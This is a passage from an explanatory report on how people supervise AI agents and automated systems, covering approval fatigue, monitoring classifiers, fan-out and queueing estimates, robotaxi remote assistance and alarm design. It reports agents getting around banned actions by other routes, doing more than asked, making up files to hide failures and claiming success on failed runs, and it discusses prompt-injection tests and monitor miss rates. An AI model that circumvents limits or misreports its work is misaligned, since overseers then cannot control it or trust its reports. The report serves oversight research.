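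International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. Governments have debated them for well over a decade, and a group of government experts began meeting in 2016. The United Nations wanted a binding ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons by 2026. But in July of that year, Just Security wrote that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagreed about how to define such weapons.

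### How people answer an agent's requests

Coding agents provide unusually good records of supervision because the software logs its requests and people's answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It attributed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, to the constant clicking. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

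Approval rates alone can't show whether people were paying attention. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, and one who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. A supervisor who approves 97% rejects 30 requests in 1,000, but may do so only because they prefer a different way of doing the task. Researchers have to show people dangerous requests to learn whether they notice the danger.

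#### A test with planted commands

Anthropic had a research company study how 1,053 paid testers handled permission requests. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about the permission requests. For comparison, Anthropic also ran the commands through its automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks actions it flags as risky.

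| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught 6, so adding them to the check would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. Those 6 are about 5% of the missed commands, a smaller share than the testers caught overall, and a second safeguard is less valuable if it fails in the same cases as the first.

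Performance also fell with repetition, as we would expect from approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. They may never have expected danger, or may not have understood the commands. They also had no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful on real projects.

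Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own settings and may have used them for different work, but it suggests that manual approval wasn't giving much protection.

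Many users had already found ways to avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### Lapsed attention or justified trust?

People may approve so much because they have stopped paying attention, or because they have learned when they can trust the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports the second explanation with data on what people do as they gain experience.

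| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users don't interrupt less, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped supervising. Anthropic thinks that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In the August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, a further reason to think that people haven't become careless about everything. A plan gives them a real choice while it is still easy to change course.

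Interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 of them. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. People who let an agent run without asking for approval also have more chances to interrupt it, and they may give it harder tasks. The interruptions show that experienced users are still involved, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

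Whether it is reasonable to trust a command without reading it carefully depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose that careful reading takes 20 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, or about 33 cents. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and careful reading always reveals it, reading is worthwhile when the average harm exceeds about $333. For agents that make mistakes equally rarely, a developer who can restore every file in a minute has good reason to skip reading most requests, but one whose agent can delete a customer database does not.

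Both readings are probably right, each about a different kind of decision. The test with planted commands is good evidence that people's attention to single commands lapses, while the rejected plans suggest that they do think about larger choices.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Its data give a good reason not to require approval every time. The advice about monitoring needs more evidence, because the testers only answered requests and nobody measured whether people who watch an agent and interrupt it catch more problems.

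### Does overseeing wear away the ability to oversee?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that there is a deeper problem than inattention, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers can't test an agent for everything it might do, and reviewing only its final output misses some errors, so people have to supervise it while it works. That requires critical judgment, knowledge of the subject and a current understanding of what the agent is doing. But people who use AI do less of the work that builds and maintains these abilities. As the agent improves, its supervisors have fewer reasons to step in and become less able to do so.

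They add that careless approval could also change how agents behave, because companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervisors even less likely to look closely. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

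The evidence for these steps varies a great deal.

| Step in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from machines | Experiments |
| People lose track of a task when a machine does it | Experiments, mostly with older automation |
| People learn less of a new skill when AI does the work | Experiments over short periods |
| Developers use risky shortcuts when they supervise agents | Interviews and personal accounts |
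| Supervising agents erodes the skills of experts | Analogy with Bainbridge's plant operators and with other uses of AI |
| Careless approval trains agents to encourage more of it | An argument from related findings |

Most of the experiments involved people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent, and supervising could also teach something. A developer who reads an agent's code and asks about the unfamiliar parts may learn techniques they would never have tried. The slogan would be more accurate as a warning about handing over work than about overseeing it.

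Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with language models showed less connectivity between brain regions. This could mean that they put in less effort while writing, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at judging essays.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the closest direct evidence, because the testers were supervising an agent. But it happened within a single session, so a night's sleep might have reversed it. To test for a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and measure their unaided work.

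The argument about training is plausible in parts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found that AI models agreed with users more than other people did, and that users trusted and preferred those models. Another study found that agents sometimes conceal their failures, for example by making up files. These findings describe parts of the possible cycle, but they don't show that careless approvals have made any agent harder to supervise.

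Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is important, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and the experienced users who interrupt more often may already be adapting.

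Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that a tired person won't read a long explanation carefully, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. Others expect better-trained AI to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the law requires supervision now, and that training on the reactions of inattentive people could make the systems worse. These replies are good reasons to look after supervisors even if the claim about lasting damage is wrong. A later section discusses the remedies they propose.

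### Fixed limits and automatic checks

Some practitioners would stop asking people to approve routine actions. They would set limits on what the agent can do, let software check its actions, and keep human attention for the exceptions. One kind of limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can't reach anything important. It is safe, but someone has to reconfigure it whenever the agent needs a new tool.

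In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

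The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent tries to run ten dangerous commands, then at the rates in Anthropic's test, supervisors would let through eight or nine of them and the check about one. Even one may be unacceptable if it deletes the only copy of something.

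Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic had an outside company, Trajectory Labs, test its models against such attacks, and none succeeded with the check on. But even without the check or other added safeguards, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test mostly measured how well the models themselves resisted those attacks and provides very little evidence of how much the check added.

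Permission requests could be more useful if they were rare. Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would make about four irreversible calls in 500. If the software can recognise those four, it can ask the supervisor about them alone, and the supervisor is much more likely to read each request than if asked about all 500.

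The supervisor's main work then comes before and after the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head reviewed every reply, she would lose the benefit of having the secretary, so she writes down its rules, the values it should respect and the situations in which it must ask her. Later she reads the logs and revises the rules. In terms of Sheridan's five tasks, most of her effort moves from monitoring to planning, instructing and learning.

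Baum and colleagues argue that she must also answer for what the secretary does, even when she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. By this they mean that she owes an explanation to the people it affects, which is different from deserving blame. They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail, and different people may be responsible for each. In the refund shop, they might look like this:

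- **Specification.** The manager forgets to set a limit on refunds.
- **Translation.** The manager asks for "no large refunds", and a programmer sets the limit at $5,000.
- **Compliance.** The software ignores the limit.
- **Inspection.** Nobody reads the log that shows the mistake.

Limits can stop a failure faster than a supervisor can if they match the failure. Suppose the shop's software pauses whenever one delivery company has five more claims than usual. On a shift with wrong delivery dates, it would pause after about an hour, with roughly $1,500 in bad payments instead of $12,000 by the end of the shift. But the manager would have to think of that failure beforehand. A limit on the total paid per hour could also catch failures nobody expected, but it would sometimes stop the software on an ordinary busy day. After each stop, the supervisor would have to work out whether something had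 failed or the day was just busy.

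## Calculating how many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor who handles only exceptions may have most of the day free. The obvious way to fill that time is to give the supervisor more systems, which also makes each one cheaper to supervise. To decide how many, the designer needs to know how long a system can go without attention and how much attention it then needs.

### The fan-out formula

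Fan-out is the number of robots, vehicles or programs that one person can run at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from *neglect time* and *interaction time*. Neglect time, as Crandall (2009) describes it, is how long a vehicle can be expected to keep performing acceptably without the operator's help. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain good performance.

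Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. During those 30 minutes the supervisor can attend to six other robots for five minutes each, so one person can supervise seven robots in total.

Each robot takes up five minutes in every 35, or 14% of the supervisor's time, so seven robots take up all of it. With seven, the supervisor has no time to rest or to help a robot that gets stuck early, and the schedule works only if the robots need attention one after another. Seven is therefore the upper limit, and a sensible designer would stay well below it.

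Interaction time is hard to measure because the operator spends much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead measures how many robots a person can operate and how long each robot stays active, then uses the formula to calculate the effort each interaction must have taken.

Neglect time ends when performance stops being acceptable, which may be long before the machine signals for help. If a coding agent misinterprets its instructions after two minutes and then keeps working for an hour, its neglect time on that task was two minutes. A system that needs constant watching, like the test car in Tempe, has a neglect time of zero, so the formula gives a fan-out of one.

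### The 70% limit and waiting times

A common rule of thumb is to keep a supervisor busy no more than 70% of the time. Four of the robots would take up 57% of the supervisor's time and five would take up 71%, so one person can supervise four under this rule.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting simulated missiles performed worse when they were busy for more than about 70% of the time. This is a good reason to be wary of keeping a supervisor fully occupied, but it doesn't show that the same threshold applies to robots or refund claims. Exceeding it by one percentage point is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse a fifth robot. The percentage also usually counts only time spent acting on the system, so it understates the workload of a supervisor who must watch between actions. Very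 low percentages carry the risk of underload.

The formula also leaves out the time that a system spends waiting for the supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this time to the calculation. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, a set of MIT student slides about the work, list three kinds of waiting:

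- **Interaction.** The vehicle waits while the supervisor understands the problem, solves it and carries out the solution.
- **Queue.** The vehicle waits while the supervisor deals with other vehicles.
- **Situation awareness.** The vehicle waits because the supervisor has not yet responded to the new situation.

The formula already includes interaction time, but the other two kinds of waiting lower the result. If each robot waits an average of five minutes before the supervisor turns to it, it loses ten minutes for every five-minute interaction. Fan-out then falls from seven to four (30 ÷ 10 + 1).

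In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the supervisor managed only exceptions, such waiting cut the prediction by 36%. The same reductions would lower the estimate of seven robots to about two and four, respectively. The exact percentages are specific to that simulation, but they give a designer good reason to measure how long supervisors take to notice a request as well as how long they take to deal with it.

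### A queue of refund claims

Waiting time depends on how many systems the operator supervises, so a designer can't look up a fixed value and add it to the formula. The designer can estimate it with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

Return to the refund supervisor who checks only flagged claims. One stream of refunds produces 24 flags in an eight-hour shift, or three an hour, and each takes an average of five minutes. Suppose the supervisor now takes on similar streams from other shops. The flags arrive at random, the supervisor handles them in order, and the cases vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait is:

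Average wait = average case length × busy share ÷ idle share

With two streams, the supervisor is busy half the time and idle half the time, so the average wait is 5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or five minutes. The model also gives the share of claims that wait longer than half an hour.

| Streams | Time busy | Average wait | Claims that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.7 minutes | 0.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 5 minutes | 2.5% |
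| 3 | 75% | 15 minutes | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Adding streams reduces idle time. A supervisor with one stream has 45 spare minutes an hour, mostly in pieces too short for other work, while one with three has only 15. But the third stream triples the average wait, although it adds no more work than the second did. When the supervisor is nearly always busy, a chance cluster of claims takes a long time to clear, and another may arrive before the first is finished.

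The model is rough, since the average waits would be half as long if every case took exactly five minutes. It still gives a better reason for limiting busy time than the 70% rule does, because it connects the limit to how much a delay matters. Nothing special happens at 70%, where the average wait is just under 12 minutes. A refund customer can easily wait 15 minutes, so three streams may be a good arrangement for the shops, but that is too long for a robotaxi to stand in a traffic lane.

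Two changes would shorten the waits without cutting anyone's workload. If two supervisors share six streams and each claim goes to whoever is free, both are still busy 75% of the time, but the average wait falls from 15 minutes to about six and a half. The shops could also let urgent claims go first. If one claim in ten is urgent, a single supervisor with three streams would reach those claims after about four minutes on average, while the others would wait about 16 minutes instead of 15. Putting urgent claims first works only if the software can identify them.

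### When several systems fail together

The queue model treats claims as unrelated, which is wrong if all the shops use the same delivery company. If that company sent wrong dates one morning, the software could immediately flag ten extra claims in each stream.

| Streams | Extra work | Spare time in each hour | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
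| 2 | 100 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 150 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 hours |

Tripling the number of streams makes the backlog last nine times as long, because the supervisor has three times the extra work and a third of the spare time. The average busy time would not reveal this, because extra work on one shift in a hundred raises a three-stream supervisor's long-run average only from 75% to 75.3%.

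Taking over a stream by hand is harder still. Pausing the software for one stream leaves the supervisor to decide 30 claims an hour, which takes 45 minutes. With two streams, flags from the other take the remaining 15 minutes. With three, the work comes to 75 minutes an hour, so the supervisor can't take over even one stream without help.

Robotaxis had a failure of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, said afterwards that its cars crossed thousands of dark junctions but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

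Systems that share software, suppliers or a power grid are likely to need attention at the same time. A designer therefore has to assign each person only as many systems as they can supervise in the worst plausible hour, or arrange for other people to help in that hour.

### Robotaxis and drones

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports that the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though it has since loosened the rule.

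Each car drives itself and requests advice when its software is uncertain, so these people don't supervise 43 cars the way the Tempe supervisor was meant to watch one. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo says its staff have never driven the cars remotely on American roads. Some of them could tell a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. A remote assistant would not be expected to spot a pedestrian and brake, so the car has to handle anything that needs a response within seconds.

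Human Progress takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. Waymo's other figures partly support this. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the staff were never idle, they could spend an average of only about 1.8 minutes on each ride. But that average could mean one short question on most rides or a long intervention on a few, which would be very different jobs.

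None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how busy the staff are or how long a car might wait. Network delays also varied, and the companies seemed to be deciding for themselves how much delay was safe. Senator Markey's office argues that a car with no one behind the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

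In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small commercial drones prohibit anyone from flying, or serving as the pilot responsible for, more than one drone at a time without a waiver. The FAA has granted waivers for light shows in which a single pilot launches hundreds of drones. Those drones follow preprogrammed paths, so the pilot doesn't have to make decisions for each one. A designer can therefore learn very little from these shows about how many drones one person can supervise when the drones have to find their own way through a city.

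### Agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, has the most detailed figures on supervising AI agents. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio compares total hours, so it doesn't mean that a typical employee could supervise six agents properly.

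Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That much waiting would be disastrous in a fleet of drones, but a waiting agent burns no fuel and blocks no road, so an employee may sensibly start more agents than they can keep busy. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

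The volume of output is more worrying. The study estimated how long a person reading 250 words a minute would need to get through everything their agents produced in a week. Hochstein gives the results for several departments.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
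| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers can't read most of what their agents write. They may not need to, since much of it is probably working notes and routine code that tests can check. But these figures cover only reading, and checking whether a legal argument or a piece of code is right usually takes longer.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. These are shares of sessions, so the share of working time may differ.

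Some employees have an agent that sorts the requests from other agents. This is the priority queue that would help the refund supervisor, and it has the same weakness. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones, comparing these to a juice box and a bleeding finger. If every request looks urgent, the supervisor has to open them all to find the important one.

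The study also found that junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and that hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. These changes fit a workplace where people spend more time deciding which of an agent's results to accept. Hochstein worries that if an industry stops hiring junior staff, it will eventually run out of senior staff.

Anthropic sells these agents and its staff are unusually keen to use them, so other companies shouldn't expect the same numbers. Still, the study shows that output per person can rise a great deal while agents wait. Engineers' code submissions increased fivefold in six months, though that count doesn't measure how good the code was or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

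### Do longer runs raise the ratio?

Agents that can complete longer tasks should need attention less often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the AI testing organisation METR, found that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated chart adds much longer tasks.

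Using these lengths, which METR calls time horizons, as neglect time in the fan-out formula would be a mistake. A time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that an AI completes in half its attempts. The agent may finish much sooner. If every attempt at such a task has an even chance of success, a supervisor has to review an average of two attempts for each success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent that lacks this context may need more help than its time horizon suggests.

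Even a real increase in neglect time raises fan-out only if review time grows by a smaller proportion. The table applies the fan-out formula to longer runs and uses the simple queue to estimate how long a finished run waits if the supervisor is busy 75% of the time.

| Length of run | Length of review | Fan-out | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 | 15 minutes |
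| 5 hours | 5 minutes | 61 | 15 minutes |
| 5 hours | 25 minutes | 13 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 5 hours | 50 minutes | 7 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

If runs and reviews both become ten times as long, the supervisor can supervise no more agents than before, and each agent waits ten times as long for a decision. A mistake early in the run can also waste five hours of work instead of half an hour.

Which row is realistic depends on how the supervisor can check the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial where people used one of two AI models to make a program run faster. Those with the stronger model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. A better agent can save a good deal of human time, at least when anyone can check the result by timing the program.

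Work that requires judgment is harder to check, and agents are worse at it. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Somebody had to read each design and think about it to find that out, since timing the work would not have shown it. A longer or more elaborate design would probably have taken longer to judge.

Data from real workplaces are another reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert one kind of score into another, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that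 large.

A manager who wants to know whether longer runs allow more agents per person can record the length of each run and each review. If reviews stay short as runs get longer, one person can supervise more agents, provided the reviews still catch mistakes. A busy supervisor may well skim five hours of an agent's work in the same five minutes they spent reviewing shorter runs.

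## Changing the job to keep the supervisor skilled and alert

When a supervisor starts skimming, changing the job is usually better than asking them to concentrate, because asking doesn't change the job that led to the skimming. Designers should start with changes that leave less to watch, because these still work when the supervisor is tired or distracted. They should then improve the displays and give the supervisor real work to do. Training, shift patterns and deliberate pauses should come last, because they depend most on people keeping up the effort.

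### Leaving less to watch

Earlier sections described cars that brake and refund software that pauses without waiting for a person. If a machine has no such safe state to enter, the designer may still be able to make its mistakes reversible.

Suppose the refund shop approves claims at once but sends the money at the end of each shift. If the supervisor discovers wrong delivery dates after six hours, about 30 bad payments worth $9,000 are still waiting, and the shop can cancel them all. Customers wait a few hours longer for their money. The delay also doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't notice until the next morning, so it has to be longer than people take to spot the problem.

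*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that AI agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending a message, or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it. But a supervisor who gets used to undoing actions may approve one that can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the action is recoverable.

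Limits prevent the machine from taking harmful actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which scientists use AI agents to run large computations. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changes there could alter their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has switched off approval requests for routine commands.

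Banning one action doesn't stop an agent from getting the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternatives when someone refuses their requests. For example, an agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it. Practitioners also reported agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

#### A trial of rules that people write themselves

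*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users could set good limits. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond what those tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

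One group of participants had to allow or refuse every action, and a second group answered only the requests that an AI model referred to them. A third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Person decides every action | AI model refers some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
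| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules had fewer requests to answer but blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant was already at work, and then they usually said yes. The difference in blocking was statistically significant when compared with the people who decided every action themselves, but not when compared with the AI model's group after correction for multiple comparisons.

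Yan can't tell why the rule writers approved so much. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, because Yan later added people only to that group. Approving $12 of travel insurance with imaginary money was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the trial gives designers good reason not to treat a rule to ask for approval as a limit.

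Software that enforces the rules makes mistakes too. Yan built a program that read descriptions of 120 software tools and sorted them by what they could do. In a simulation, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

#### Planning first, and checking by machine

A supervisor can also prevent trouble by agreeing on a plan with the agent before it starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. This fits the advice to prevent errors before relying on anyone to catch them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents confirm a task's goal and scope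 at the start, as well as asking about single actions along the way.

Other AI models can do some of the monitoring. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models stepped into other agents' work partway through, and the best of them produced a net gain of 29.1 points. One model interrupted 8 of 25 runs that were going well, although this did little harm in the test. False alarms could do much more harm where an interruption stops a factory line or delays a patient's treatment.

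The Fitts report suggests reversing the roles, so that machines monitor people. In the refund shop, the supervisor would decide each claim without seeing the software's answer, and the software would flag any decision that differed from its own. The supervisor could not simply click "approve", and so would stay in practice. But the shop would save very little labour, and the supervisor might become careless if the software caught every mistake.

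### Alarms that people still answer

If the supervisor still has to do some watching, an alarm can tell them when to look. The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so if designers make an alarm sensitive enough to catch nearly all of them, most alarms may be false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that well over half of the alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft.

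In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. It checks for signs of trouble such as long output, unusual changes on the screen, and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's written reasoning. It caught 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and gave a false alarm on 6.6% of successful ones. When a stronger AI model took over after an alarm, completed tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

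About one run in five failed in that test. The table shows how useful the same alarm would be with more reliable agents, if its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

| Runs that fail | Alarms in 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 137 | 62% |
| 1% | 70 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 0.6% |

As the agents improve, the supervisor gets about half as many alarms, but only 6% of them are correct. They can still be worth answering. In the refund shop, calling a customer saves more than it costs whenever the chance of an error is above about 1.1%. But a supervisor who has just answered 15 false alarms may not bother with the next.

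Raising the alarm threshold makes alarms more believable, but more failures go undetected. A better approach is to make alarms quick to check. An alarm that reads "12 claims from one delivery company in an hour, usual number 3" takes seconds to assess, while one that reads "anomaly detected" may lead to a long search. Designers can also rank alarms by the harm that would follow, as long as the machine can estimate that harm reliably.

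A supervisor who assumes that no alarm means success can also be wrong. In Kumar and colleagues' test, about 13% of the runs without an alarm would still have failed, compared with 20% of all runs.

### Do explanations improve checking?

Many permission requests don't give people enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had given them too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Designers should show both the command and what it will change.

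It is less clear whether people check better when they can see a machine's reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that searches the web to answer questions. In the first comparison, of three kinds of summary, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who saw the flowchart often defended a wrong answer by saying that the process had been reasonable.

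The researchers then built a display around that list, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Twelve people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
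| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. The small rise in correct judgments came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display but accepted with the new one. The new display helped people catch errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one.

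The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning could produce a tick for a requirement the agent hadn't met. The study had only 12 participants, so the result is far from final. But it shows why designers should measure how many errors people catch, not just ask whether they like or trust a display.

Research on older kinds of automation is more favourable. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does, and concluded that people's trust was better matched to the machine when they could see what it was doing and why. Knowing that a machine has changed mode is useful because it affects what the supervisor should do next, but a persuasive explanation of the machine's answer may only make a wrong answer look better. Designers can therefore show modes,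 limits and intended actions with some confidence, but should test explanations of results much more carefully.

### Evidence from outside the machine

A machine's own report is least useful when the machine has failed without detecting it. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs and reported failure in none. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a smaller case in which an agent's log listed three items as added to a food order. The user believed the log, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

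The supervisor therefore needs evidence from somewhere else and has to know what to look for in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed all the visible tests but had a fault. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

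People fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond running the required tests, but their extra checks were often too general, such as repeating an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the fault at once, because the balance should have been zero.

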